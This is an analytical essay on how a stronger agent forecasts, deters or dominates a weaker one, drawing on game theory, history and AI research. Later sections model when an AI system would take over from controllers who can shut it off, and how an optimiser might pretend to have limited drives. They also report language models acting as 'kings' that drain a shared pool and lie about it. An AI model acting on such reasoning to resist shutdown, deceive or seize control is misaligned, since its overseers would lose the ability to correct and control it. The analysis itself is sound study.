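They assume that the agent acts as if it has a model of causes and effects, and chooses whatever serves its goal best according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about what its actions lead to in the familiar setting. The observer has seen the results of every action there and knows how well each result served the agent's goal.

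Their main bound gives the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out an action. In the simplest case, each result is a success or a failure, the agent learns nothing else before acting, and the new setting fixes one condition that used to vary. The observer can rule out action $a$ if and only if there is another action $b$ for which

$$P_b(\text{condition and success})+P_a(\text{condition and failure})>1$$

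Both probabilities come from the familiar setting. The sum has to be this large because the observer has never seen the outcome of imposing the condition in cases where it would not have held naturally. The agent might believe that $a$ would always succeed in those cases and $b$ would always fail.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Among the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 2 worked half the time. Suppose doctors give every patient a drug that makes their blood pressure good. An observer still can't rule out that the AI will choose treatment 2, because it may believe that patients who owe their good blood pressure to the drug respond differently from the others. To rule it out, the share of patients who had good blood pressure and for whom treatment 1 worked (0.4), plus the share who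 had good blood pressure and for whom treatment 2 failed (0.2), would have to exceed 1, and the total is only 0.6.

If the condition held in only 40% of cases, the sum could never exceed 0.8, so no record of success would be enough for A to be sure what B will do. A would be in a better position if it planned to dam a river that was already low in 80% of years. If selling in the town always paid B well in those years and selling at home never did, the sum is 1.6, and A can be sure that B won't sell at home once the dam is built.

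An observer who knows only that something has changed can't rule out anything. Watching the agent in several different settings narrows the possibilities, and so does knowing more about what causes what. The possibilities widen if the agent's beliefs may be mistaken. In the medical example, the AI might believe treatment 2 is up to 40 percentage points better, or up to 55 points if its beliefs about the familiar setting may be slightly wrong. If the AI might also have a different goal from the one it appears to have, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the observer can't make this kind of forecast.

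These limits keep A from being certain, but it can often still make a good guess. Most doctors would bet on treatment 1, and they would probably be right. But if A could lose its storehouse because of one wrong forecast, a good guess may not be enough. A's forecasts are least reliable when it introduces a new kind of control, because there is no record of how B responds to it.

### Randomising and refusing

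B can defend itself by acting unpredictably. Hartline gives a short proof that a learner has to randomise to be safe from an opponent that knows the rule it uses to choose. If B doesn't randomise, the opponent can foresee each choice and set its reward to 0 and the reward for every other choice to 1. B then gets no reward, although repeating at least one of the actions would have given a reward of 1 in half the rounds or more.

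Randomising also has a drawback when the other agent wants to help. In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) imagine two-armed slot machines in which only one arm pays out each round. Some machines use information about the player's strategy to place the reward. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin wins half the time on any machine. By Ortega and Legg's formula, a player who picks predictably wins about 28% of the time on a hostile machine and 13% on a more hostile one, but 72% on a friendly one. If A left its tools for B in whichever field it expected B to plough next, B would be worse off keeping its plans secret.

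In a constant-sum game, B can protect itself completely against A's predictions by choosing its moves at random with the right probabilities. In matching pennies, for example, B wins half the time by tossing its coin, even if A knows that it does so, as long as A can't predict how the coin will land.

Flipping a coin doesn't help B in the up-and-down game, where it would earn B an average of 0.5 whatever A did. B could do better by refusing to play right unless A plays down more often. When A plays up 49% of the time, playing left instead of right lowers B's average by only 0.02 units but lowers A's from 3.49 to 1.49. If B had a fixed rule of playing right only when A committed to down at least 90% of the time, A would do best to commit to exactly 90%, and would then average 3.1 while B averaged 0.9. The rule works only if A believes B will follow it, so B also needs some ability to commit.

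### How much better must A's forecasts be?

When B can act physically, a forecast is useful to A only if it helps A prevent or punish B's actions. Suppose B can raid any of ten storehouses, each worth 10 units to B, and would lose 20 units if caught. By the deterrence condition, A has to catch B more than a third of the time. With one guard and no idea where B will go, A catches B one time in ten, so A's forecasts have to be right more than three times as often as a random guess. With only two storehouses, a random guess is right half the time, so A can deter B without a forecast.

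The forecast also has to come early enough. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that an agent seeking dominance has to predict further ahead than its rival's reaction time and any delays in communication. If A's guards need three days to reach a storehouse, a forecast of tomorrow's raid comes too late for them to protect it.

Takahashi expects prediction to matter more when agents control similar amounts of matter and energy, but thinks a slight advantage in prediction won't be enough. In many problems, each extra step multiplies the calculation needed. If B can do any of ten things each day, A needs ten times as much computing to check every possibility one day further ahead, so a thousandfold advantage in computing lets A look only three days further. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing than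 its rivals to be sure of fending them off. A smaller lead might still become permanent if an agent gained it by luck and used it before the others caught up.

Takahashi's argument concerns certainty of winning and is not supported by data. A doesn't have to check every possibility if B has regular habits, such as going to market every Tuesday. Against the mean-based learner, A gained 900 units by knowing B's rule and needed hardly any computing. A modest advantage can therefore be worth a lot in repeated dealings with an agent that follows a known rule. Takahashi's argument is more persuasive for a single conflict in which B can do something new.

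Even a perfect forecast is worth no more than the loss it lets A avoid. If A knows that B will burn down a storehouse holding 30 units tonight, but can't stop B and can move only 10 units before dark, the forecast lets A save only those 10 units.

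## Is a predictable agent also a more threatening one?

Forecasts of B's behaviour are most useful to A when B could seriously harm A, but the agents that are easiest to forecast may also be the most likely to do that harm. An optimiser with a known goal takes the option that best serves the goal, so A can predict its choice by comparing the options. For the same reason, it will use any opening A leaves that serves the goal. A satisficer might take any option that is good enough, so A can't tell which one to expect, but it has less reason to take a harmful one.

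Each half of this tradeoff has some support, though nobody seems to have published the tradeoff in quite this form. *Being and Acting Rational*, a column about software agents on the web, observes that rational people tend to be more predictable. For the other half, Ortega and Legg argue that an agent that doesn't try to maximise its winnings, or can't, chooses without regard to where its opponent has put the reward. A more effective agent reacts to the opponent's choice and seems to anticipate it, so an opponent who wants to keep the agent's winnings low will see it as an enemy.

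### An opening that A has overlooked

Suppose B can get what it needs in any of five ways each year. One is through a drain that A has never noticed, under the wall of A's storehouse. If the drain is the best option, an optimiser uses it in the first year. A satisficer that picks one of the five at random each year, with equal probability, uses the drain one year in five on average. But the chance that it uses the drain at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 98.8%.

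The satisficer therefore mostly delays the harm, by about four years on average, which helps A only if A uses the time. Suppose A has a one in four chance of finding the drain at the end of each year. A then has an even chance of finding the drain before a satisficer uses it, but no chance of finding it before an optimiser does. If A instead reviews B's plans in advance, catches nine harmful plans in ten, and blocks the drain as soon as it catches one, either kind of agent gets through one time in ten, though the satisficer takes longer to try.

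The result also depends on the satisficer choosing again every year. If it keeps repeating its first choice, there is an 80% chance that it never uses the drain. Having more harmless options also lowers the risk. With 50 acceptable options instead of five, a satisficer that chooses again every year has a 33% chance of using the drain within 20 years.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless very good programming stops them from becoming maximisers. This is about right for a satisficer that chooses afresh and has plenty of time, even if it never becomes a maximiser, but too pessimistic for one with steady habits.

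### What A has to know to forecast an optimiser

A can predict what an optimiser will do only as well as it knows the optimiser's options. Suppose A knows that B, an optimiser, wants grain and has found four ways for B to get more, worth 8, 6, 3 and 1 units. With no guards, A expects B to take the option worth 8. If A guards that one, it expects B to take the option worth 6. If A guards all four, it expects B to stay at home, but B gets in through a drain that A had not considered. Guarding the known options better therefore makes an optimiser more certain to use one that A has missed.

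A can still make some predictions from knowing B's goal. An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win, but not the moves. Similarly, A can predict that B will end up with more grain if there is any way to get it, so A has good reason to look for drains.

A is the stronger agent, so it should usually do better than the amateur. The blog post *more on predicting agents* describes an agent that acts according to a polynomial, a formula built from powers of a number, and a predictor that can use only polynomials up to a certain degree (highest power). The predictor can in principle forecast the agent perfectly if its limit is higher than the degree of the agent's polynomial, but it will usually get some cases wrong if its limit is lower. In this model, A's extra capability lets it represent how B decides. But the post assumes that the predictor can observe everything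 relevant to the agent's choice, and A has not observed the drain.

A also has to know what B believes. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses between honesty and deception when the real risk of detection makes deception a bad bet. The agent's long-run behaviour depends on which detection rates its picture of the world allows it to believe in. Suppose B gains 10 units if it takes a field undetected and loses 20 if A catches it. B does best to hold back if the chance of detection is above one third, and the real chance is one half. If B can only believe in rates between 10% and 30%, it will keep taking fields however often A catches it. With the same goal and the same real risk, B will never take a field if it can only believe in rates between 40% and 60%.

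B's patience matters as much as its beliefs. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) argues that an AI system with harmful goals, and no built-in aversion to gaining power at people's expense, will choose confrontation if it is far-sighted enough. Suppose B would lose 20 units of reward now by fighting, but gain one extra unit every year from then on. If B values each year's reward at 94% of the previous year's, the extra units are worth about 17 to it, which is less than it would lose, so it doesn't fight. If the figure is 96%, they are worth 25 and it fights. A would have to measure B's patience very precisely to tell which version of B it faced, and the two might behave identically until the fight.

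An optimiser is easy to forecast in a familiar setting where A knows its options, beliefs and patience. In such settings, A is also least likely to have left a weakness that the optimiser could exploit.

### What is it worth to know B's threshold?

A satisficer can reduce what A keeps even if it never does any harm, because A may have to leave it more than it needs. Suppose B's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30 units. If A leaves B less than its threshold, a conflict follows and A loses 30 units, however it divided the 100.

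If A leaves 20 units, B's threshold is higher half the time, so A keeps 80 but loses an average of 15 to conflict, for a net 65. Leaving one more unit lowers the chance of conflict by a twentieth, which saves A 1.5 units on average. Since this is more than the unit given up, A does best to leave 30 and keep 70. If A knew the threshold, it would leave exactly that much, which is 20 units on average, and would keep an average of 80, or 10 more than it keeps without knowing.

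Partial knowledge gives A part of that benefit. If A learns only whether the threshold is above or below 20, it leaves 30 when the threshold is above 20 and 20 when it is below, and keeps 75 on average.

With these figures, whether A is better off with an optimiser or with a satisficer whose threshold it doesn't know depends on how many units A's guards use up. Suppose the guards can hold the optimiser at 20 units. If they use up 8 units, A keeps 72, which is more than it keeps with the satisficer. If they use up 12, A keeps 68, which is less. A does best with a satisficer whose threshold it knows, because it then keeps 80 on average and needs no guards.

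A can't rely on asking B for its threshold, because B would gain by answering "30" whatever its real threshold is. B could also hide its threshold by behaving erratically, though a commenter on *more on predicting agents* points out that acting at random makes an agent worse at getting what it wants.

Secrecy can also hurt B badly. A can always take all 100 units and accept a certain conflict. If a conflict costs 30, A ends up with 70, the same as if it left B 30 units and avoided conflict. But if a conflict costs only 25 and A doesn't know B's threshold, A does best to take everything and fight, which leaves it with 75. If A knows the threshold, it leaves B enough to avoid conflict whenever the threshold is below 25, which is three times in four. B then has good reason to let A learn its threshold, provided the threshold is low.

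### Agents with several limited drives

Some people hold that contented agents are more predictable than optimisers. They mean agents with several limited drives, each of which switches on when something runs short and off when there is enough. Suppose B needs grain, firewood and water. While all three stores are full, B has no motive to trespass. When B's woodpile runs low, A knows to watch the forest. An optimiser, by contrast, might trade peacefully with A for 30 years and then attack because it had calculated that this would bring slightly more grain over the following century. To predict the attack, A would have to repeat the whole calculation.

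This is a good argument about when B will turn against A, but it is less informative about how, since a B that is short of wood might buy some, cut down A's trees or burn A's fence. The difficulty with the satisficer that chooses evenly among acceptable options was in forecasting how it would act. The two views are therefore compatible, and whether timing or method matters more depends on A's defences. If A can protect everything for a few weeks but not all year, it mainly needs to know when B will turn against it.

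A also needs to know all of B's drives and be able to see how well B has met each one. More drives create more occasions for trouble. If B has five drives, and each is unmet 5% of the time independently of the others, at least one is unmet about 23% of the time.

Sceptics ask whether such an agent also tries to prevent future shortages. If it does, it may want permanent control of the forest, and A again faces something close to an optimiser. But a wish for security can also be limited. B might stop worrying once it has enough wood for two winters, as most households do.

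If A can predict B's behaviour from its visible needs, A's enemies can use those needs to manipulate B. For example, they could burn B's woodpile to send B into A's forest. Optimisers have a similar weakness, since anyone who understands a mistake in an optimiser's picture of the world can exploit it, but such mistakes are usually harder to find than a visible need.

An optimiser might also pretend to have limited drives. Defenders of the view reply that pretending would be hard work, because the optimiser would have to invent plausible needs and keep deciding whether to stop pretending. That seems optimistic, because if agents with limited drives really exist, the optimiser can copy their habits and reconsider only when a rare opportunity appears. A better reply, for AI systems, is that training may seldom reward a talent for betrayal that would rarely show, so the talent may never develop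 very far.

The case for limited drives rests on everyday experience with people and firms, whose needs are familiar. A landlord who wants rent money for food and status is easy to deal with partly because his tenants want the same things. An AI system's drives might be just as limited but much harder to recognise.

### Able subordinates and loyal ones

A ruler choosing a chief adviser, or vizier, has to weigh usefulness against threat. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) develop a model of this choice that they first published in 2011 as *Dictators and Their Viziers*. The ruler is sometimes vulnerable to being overthrown but can't tell when. A precaution would keep the ruler safe, but the ruler would rather not take it needlessly. The vizier receives a signal about whether the ruler is vulnerable, and a more competent vizier's signal is more often right. A vizier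 who secretly favours the opposition can falsely report that the ruler is safe.

A more competent vizier can better judge when betrayal will succeed. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 30% of the time. One candidate for vizier correctly judges 90% of the time whether the ruler is vulnerable, and another does so only 60% of the time. A vizier gets 10 units for staying loyal, 15 if his lie brings the opposition to power, and nothing if his lie fails.

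| Vizier's judgement | Chance the ruler really is vulnerable, after a signal of danger | Average gain from lying | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 79% | 11.9 | 10 |
| Right 60% of the time | 39% | 5.9 | 10 |

Both viziers would welcome a new regime equally, but only the able one lies. The less able one tells the truth because he can't be sure enough that the ruler would fall.

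A loyal but poor vizier gives bad advice, missing 40% of real dangers, so the ruler falls 12% of the time. The ruler would fall only 3% of the time with an able and loyal vizier, but 30% of the time with an able and disloyal one. If the ruler can't tell which able candidates are loyal, the poor vizier is the safer choice once more than a third of the able ones would betray the ruler. The poor vizier also raises a false alarm on 40% of the occasions when there is no danger, so the ruler will take a lot of needless precautions.

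In this model, competence makes an agent both more threatening and harder to predict, because what the able vizier does depends on information the ruler doesn't have. The poor vizier is honest whatever he sees. So the most predictable agent here is the least threatening, the reverse of the pattern with an optimiser and a satisficer. But his loyalty would end if somebody better informed told him that the ruler was about to fall, or if the opposition offered him 26 units instead of 15.

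Egorov and Sonin use the model to explain why long-serving dictators make disastrous decisions. A ruler who has repressed opponents can expect harsher treatment after losing power, and so puts more weight on loyalty, appoints less competent advisers and ends up in an "informational bubble". As evidence, they report that Vladimir Putin gave high-level posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and that he ignored experts who didn't support the war before he invaded Ukraine.

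The tradeoff has better support than its application to the invasion. Egorov and Sonin cite five studies, published between 2015 and 2024, that found the tradeoff in different settings. They acknowledge that the evidence about the invasion is largely anecdotal. A simpler explanation is that dictators gather power over time until nobody can stop their mistakes. Both explanations could be true. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two researchers called the original version a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

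A ruler may have other ways to use able people safely. Egorov and Sonin mention a model by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general and then keeps him short of funds. This doesn't affect the general's judgement, but it leaves him fewer resources for a rebellion.

The threat can also come from the adviser's own ambition. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, point out that economists usually take for granted who is the supervisor and who is the subordinate, which makes little sense in a dictatorship. In their model, as Gehlbach describes it in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, the deputy can try to take the ruler's place. Rulers generally pick someone neither too competent nor too incompetent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A ruler who would probably lose a contest for power may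 go without a regular deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. More capable rulers can accept more capable deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü.

Gehlbach uses these men to illustrate the model, not to test it. But if the model is right, the gap in capability between A and B matters more than B's capability alone. An A that is far ahead can accept a B that a weaker A would have to turn away.

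### Reducing the harm another agent could do

A may be able to make B less dangerous without learning anything more about it. Li and Dennis measure B's power over A as the reward A can expect if everybody behaves as usual, minus the reward A could expect if B took the most harmful possible action against it for one step and then went back to normal. (This differs from POWER, which measures what an agent could achieve for itself.) Li and Dennis's measure doesn't depend on how likely the hostile act is, so A can use it without knowing what B wants.

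They then train agents to balance the two aims:

$$\text{score}=\text{task reward}-\lambda\times\text{power of others over the agent}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the agent minds depending on its partner. In one of the paper's small games, a risky move earns 3 units, or nothing if the partner attacks, while a safe move always earns 2. The partner's power is 3 after the risky move and 0 after the safe one. The risky move therefore scores $3-3\lambda$ and the safe move scores 2, so the safe move is better whenever $\lambda$ is above one third.

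Li and Dennis tested this in a simulated kitchen where two cooks make onion soup and tomato soup. Each cook has a private pot some distance away, and they share a closer one. They make the most soup, nine portions, if one cook uses the shared pot and the other uses a private pot. But the cook walking to the private pot passes the shared one and could ruin the soup in it by adding the wrong ingredient, which nobody can take out. If both use their private pots, they make eight portions and neither can spoil the other's soup.

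| | Trained for reward alone | Trained to limit power as well |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 104.9 | 94.4 |
| Power over the first cook | 217.1 | 86.0 |
| Power over the second cook | 203.8 | 76.6 |

Each cook gave up 10.5 points of reward (10%), and the power each had over the other fell by roughly 130 points (about 60%). This trade is worthwhile for an agent that dislikes a point of power at least 8% as much as it values a point of reward.

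Giving up some reward to limit power is much easier to justify when one hostile act could be a disaster. In a second version, the ingredients were chemicals, and mixing them caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. Agents trained for reward alone had, on average, well over 100,000 points of power over each other. Training them to limit power reduced this to about 135 points and lowered the reward from 104.7 to 94.2, almost the same drop as before.

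A simpler training method was less reliable in the explosive kitchen. It made one agent turn hostile at random moments, without calculating anyone's power, so that its partner would learn to be careful. Li and Dennis expected it to fail because the chance of a hostile act was only one in 10,000 per step. It did better than that, but it needed a lot of tuning. Depending on the settings, the agents either failed to limit power at all or settled on an assembly line, which avoided the risk of an explosion but was less productive than the other method's solution. Li and Dennis also warn against penalising power only at the start of a task. An agent trained that way is prepared for only one failure, so it would trust its partner completely again after the partner's first hostile act.

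These are small simulations in which both agents share a goal. The measure counts only one hostile step, so a partner that stayed hostile could do more damage than it shows. The better of the two methods also needs a simulator that can replay a moment with a different action, which A rarely has for a real neighbour.

If A could reduce B's threat by a similar proportion, it would have much less need to forecast B. Suppose A would lose 12 units in a conflict with B instead of 30. Taking everything and fighting would then leave A with 88 units, while leaving B enough to avoid a conflict would give A at most 90. Knowing B's threshold would be worth only about 0.1 units to A on average, compared with 10 before. But A left B a share only because it feared the losses from a conflict, so if B understands this, it will resist any attempt to make it harmless.

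## When does domination fail, or cost more than it yields?

A may leave B a share even if it has nothing to fear from B, because taking too much can make A worse off. If A takes all 20 units of this year's grain, B may plant less next year, and A will then have less to take.

### The stationary bandit

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson based a theory of government on the difference between roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit who passes through a village once does best to take everything. A stationary bandit, who settles there and keeps other bandits out, has reason to take less, because part of whatever the villagers grow next year will be his. One of Olson's examples was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. He taxed the people in his territory heavily, but most of them still preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed.

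Suppose B would harvest 80 units a year if A took nothing. For every ten percentage points of A's tax, B harvests 8 fewer units, because it gains less from extra work.

| Tax | B harvests | A takes | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A does best with a tax of 50%, which leaves B with 20 units. A also has some reason to help B. If a dam would add 10 units to the harvest, A would collect 5 of them, so A will build the dam if it costs less than 5. If the dam costs 7, A won't build it, even though A and B together would gain 3 units. Olson said such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the territory, because he takes a large enough share of its output to care whether it prospers.

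The bandit's restraint depends on whether he expects to stay. A ruler who fears a coup next month has reason to take whatever he can now, which is why Olson thought subjects might sincerely wish a king a long life and a clear successor. Rebels who threaten a ruler but fail to remove him could lead him to take more from his subjects.

B is still dominated. A sets the tax, and keeps it at 50% only because a higher tax would bring in less.

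### An AI with an interest in human output

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies Olson's argument to an AI system that rules over people. The AI gives human welfare no weight. It wants something that people produce, such as zinc, and it is too strong for them to punish or escape. Each year it can pay for the zinc, tax it or take all of it. Paying is the worst choice for the AI, so it never pays. Taking everything brings in the most that year, but people produce less from then on.

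The AI does best to tax if

$$\delta(S-s)\ge S-T$$

$S$ is what A gets by taking everything the first time, $s$ is what it gets each year after that, and $T$ is the yearly tax. $\delta$ is A's patience, meaning how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Suppose A could seize 20 units from B this year and 4 a year afterwards, or tax B 8 units every year. A then taxes B if $\delta$ is at least 12/16, or 75%.

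Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. A condition of the same form would apply if people could move to a rival AI's territory, because the first AI would lose their output when they left. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

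The argument is weakest in explaining why such an AI would still want human work. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at mining zinc may gain by leaving the mining to them and spending its time on something more valuable. But this means only that human work has some value, which may be less than the value of the food and land people use. After tractors arrived, horses could still pull ploughs, but most farmers stopped keeping them because their work was no longer worth the feed.

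Patience can also lead A to get rid of B. Suppose A could spend 100 units on machines that would farm B's land and bring in 12 units a year from next year, instead of the 8 it gets in tax. At a patience of 75%, A values the extra 4 units a year at only 12 units today, so it doesn't buy the machines. At 99%, it values them at 396, so it buys the machines and gets rid of B. With these figures, A robs B if its patience is below 75%, taxes B if it is between 75% and about 96%, and replaces B if it is higher. Thompson's model does not include this option, so its prediction of restraint applies only to people whom the AI can't cheaply replace.

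Thompson also considers an AI with no long-term stake and only one opportunity to take from people, drawing on the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live, which leaves nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants zinc then has to pay in advance and collect later. If the zinc is worth 10 units to it and its best alternative is worth 6, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at 60% or more of immediate delivery. Otherwise it ignores people, who stay poor but keep what they have.

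This works only if B can refuse to produce. If A is strong enough to rob B, it could presumably also force B to produce, like the employer who hired guards. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people and argues that it would at least keep them healthy enough to be productive. In the model, the AI also cannot take back its advance payment when it collects the zinc. If it could, it would have little reason to deal honestly, and people who expected this would have little reason to produce anything for it.

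### Language models as bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests whether language models preserve a shared resource when given power over it. The design follows an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. An ordinary agent can take up to $30 per round. Whatever remains in the pool doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left in the pool.

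Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, all four agents are equal. In the second, one agent is a boss who moves last, after seeing what the others took, but can still take only $30. In the third, one agent is a king, who also moves last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the others how big the pool is before they choose, and can lie about it.

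Eleven models played each version five times. The table combines the results for all of them.

| | Games in which the pool lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Share of the remaining pool the leader took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 52 of 55 | 11.7 | – |
| Boss | 36 of 55 | 9.5 | 32% |
| King | 15 of 55 | 5.0 | 57% |
| King who can lie | 7 of 55 | 3.7 | 70% |

Removing the leader's $30 limit caused most of the damage to the pool. For the six models that Borah analysed most closely, the pool lasted longer under the boss than under the king in 22 of 30 matched pairs of games, and the reverse was true in only one. Kings who could lie about the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds. For these six models, lying didn't significantly shorten the pool's life, but it made the payoffs less equal.

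Greed usually left the king worse off too. Suppose the other three agents take $9 each, leaving $93. A king who takes all $93 earns $31 and ends the game, while one who takes $33 earns $26 that round and lets the pool refill, so it can earn $312 over 12 rounds. For six of the eleven models, the four agents under a king who couldn't lie earned less in total than one agent earned on average under a boss. GPT-5's four agents, for example, earned $185 in total under a king and about $235 each under a boss.

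The models could apparently identify the better strategy. In a separate test, six of them chose between taking as much as possible at once and a sustainable plan that yielded more in the long run, and all six got at least 92% of the questions right. GPT-4o-mini was one of the six, yet as king it took 96% of what remained and ended every game in the first round. This is a problem for Thompson's argument, in which the AI both identifies its long-term interest and acts on it.

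GPT-4o behaved more like Olson's bandit. As king it kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in all five games, typically taking about $15 a round. In the last round it took about $75, and its stated reason was that there was "no need to consider sustainability" any more.

The experiment shows that these models often waste a resource when nothing limits them, but it can't show how a society would respond, because the weaker agents couldn't talk to each other, leave, or punish the king. The pool also refills by itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether a king would hold back to keep others working. Five games per model is a small sample, especially because Borah turned off the models' usual randomness. Some of the models were already old in 2026.

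Borah checked whether the models were just acting out the word "king" by giving the roles neutral names, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly as before. The comparison with people covers only the first round, because the original experiment had just one. Human kings took $18.16 on average, close to GPT-4o's $17.40 but far below GPT-4o-mini's $72.60.

Restraint could also disappear when a model gained a new power. As king, Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved the pool in every game when it couldn't lie, but once it could lie, the pool never lasted beyond the third round.

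### Why the poorer side may fight harder

Unlike Borah's weaker agents, real ones can often fight. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why the poorer side in a conflict often narrows the gap with the richer side. In his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. In the simplest version, their output goes into a common pool, and each side receives a share equal to its share of the total fighting effort.

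Suppose A has 80 units and B has 20. Each unit a side spends on fighting increases its share of what the two sides produce but reduces the total. This trade-off is the same for both sides, so each would spend 25 units on fighting if it had enough. B has only 20, so it spends them all. A's best response is to spend about 25 and produce with the other 55. A ends up with 31 units and B with 25, more than B had at the start.

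A would therefore gain a lot from a settlement. If it could give B 25 units in return for a lasting peace, it would keep 75 instead of 31. But B might use the 25 units to fight again.

Hirshleifer also pointed out that the paradox disappears when fighting is decisive enough that a small advantage in effort wins a much larger share. A gap in capability has a similar effect.

| | A spends on fighting | A ends with | B ends with |
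|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | 25 | 31 | 25 |
| A fights four times as well per unit | 16 | 49 | 16 |
| Equal skill, but shares depend on the cube of the effort | 31 | 39 | 10 |

B spends all 20 of its units in each case. With equal skill, it ends with 45% of what remains. In the other two cases, it ends with 24% and 21%, barely more than the 20% it started with, and the total is also much smaller.

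The paradox of power therefore applies mainly to differences in wealth. B can expect little benefit from it if A is also much better at fighting, or if one battle settles the conflict. It also assumes that B is free to put all its resources into fighting, and A can prevent this by restricting B's access to weapons.

### Coalitions against would-be dominators

Weaker agents can also combine against a stronger one. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that people in small hunting and gathering societies want to dominate others as much as anyone does, but want even more to avoid being dominated, so they act together against anyone who tries to become a boss. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group keeps down the individual who would otherwise be on top.

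The group usually starts with mild sanctions such as ridicule or gossip. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, for example, people make fun of a successful hunter's kill so that he doesn't become proud. If this fails, people may ignore the bully's orders or move away from him, and in extreme cases they kill him. Most would-be bosses presumably stop well before that. Weapons help such coalitions, since even the strongest hunter is vulnerable to a spear while he sleeps.

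A coalition can prevent domination only if no agent is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose A has a strength of 40 and four others have 15 each, or 60 together. If one deserts, the other three still have 45, which is enough to beat A, but if two desert, the remaining two have only 30 and lose. If A has a strength of 80 and the others have 20 between them, the coalition fails even if nobody deserts.

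The weaker agents may have enough combined strength and still not use it. Each may prefer to let the others take the risk, and A can try to divide them by bribing two of the four to desert. A small band has some advantages because its members know each other, share meat and quickly hear about threats. The coalition also has to act while it is still the stronger side, which it will no longer be if A's strength doubles from 40 to 80 before the others agree on a plan.

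Boehm's evidence comes mostly from anthropologists' descriptions of societies in recent centuries, and it is less certain that people lived this way for most of prehistory. But there are enough cases to show that a group of roughly equal agents can, for a long time, dominate a stronger one that tries to rule it.

### When would an AI confront its controllers?

B may also resist alone if it expects to win. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models an AI system (B) whose controllers (A) can switch it off. B earns one unit of reward for every step it keeps running. At each step, A shuts it down permanently with probability $p$. B can instead spend one step taking over, which reduces its reward by $C$ units but always succeeds and prevents anyone from switching it off afterward.

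With patience $\gamma$, cooperating is worth this much to B on average:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Taking over at once is worth

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-C$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $p$ is 1%, cooperating is worth 50.25 units to B, and taking over is worth 99 units minus B's losses from the conflict. B therefore confronts A if those losses are less than 48.75 units. The table gives this limit for other values.

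| Risk of shutdown per step | Highest cost B would accept, patience 0.9 | Highest cost B would accept, patience 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never confronts | 8.0 |
| 1% | Never confronts | 48.8 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 89.8 |

Patience restrained Thompson's AI, but it makes B more dangerous. Thompson's AI already rules and stands to lose future taxes, whereas B is under someone else's control and stands to gain a future without the off switch. An impatient B may not confront A even if the conflict itself carries no penalty, because taking over uses up a step in which B could have earned reward. Without a penalty, B confronts A only if its patience is above $1/(1+\sqrt{p})$, which is about 0.91 when the risk is 1%.

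The paper also argues that peace can be stable only if B would be worse off confronting A, because otherwise A will expect an attack and shut B down first. This resembles the preventive attack on a rising agent. But the argument treats B's incentive as fixed, when it depends on a risk of shutdown that A controls. At a patience of 0.99, reducing that risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss B would accept in a conflict from 48.8 units to 8.0. If B would lose 20 units in a conflict, A can have peace by credibly promising to use the off switch less often. However, A would then have less protection if B turned out to be dangerous for some other reason.

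The paper also concludes that an aligned AI, one whose goals match what people want, never confronts them. This follows almost immediately from modeling alignment as a penalty for confrontation larger than anything the AI could gain. Designers still have to find out how to build in such a penalty.

The assumption that a takeover always succeeds matters a great deal. Suppose B gets nothing after a failed attempt and loses 10 units to the conflict either way. With a patience of 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk, B then needs a chance of success above 61% for an attempt to be worthwhile. A can therefore deter a takeover attempt by making success less likely, even if it can't increase B's losses from conflict.

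The model also assumes that B is an optimiser. Suppose instead that B is a picker with a threshold of 40 units. Cooperating is worth 50.25, which meets the threshold, but taking over also meets it if the cost is 59 or less, so B might do either. If the threshold is 60, cooperating isn't good enough, and B will look for another option.

Even if the target agent, B, only wants to finish a job, it may confront A. If B has a 1% risk of being shut down after each step, it has a 91% chance of finishing a ten-step job. Taking over first would raise that chance to 100% if the takeover were certain to succeed and didn't endanger the job.

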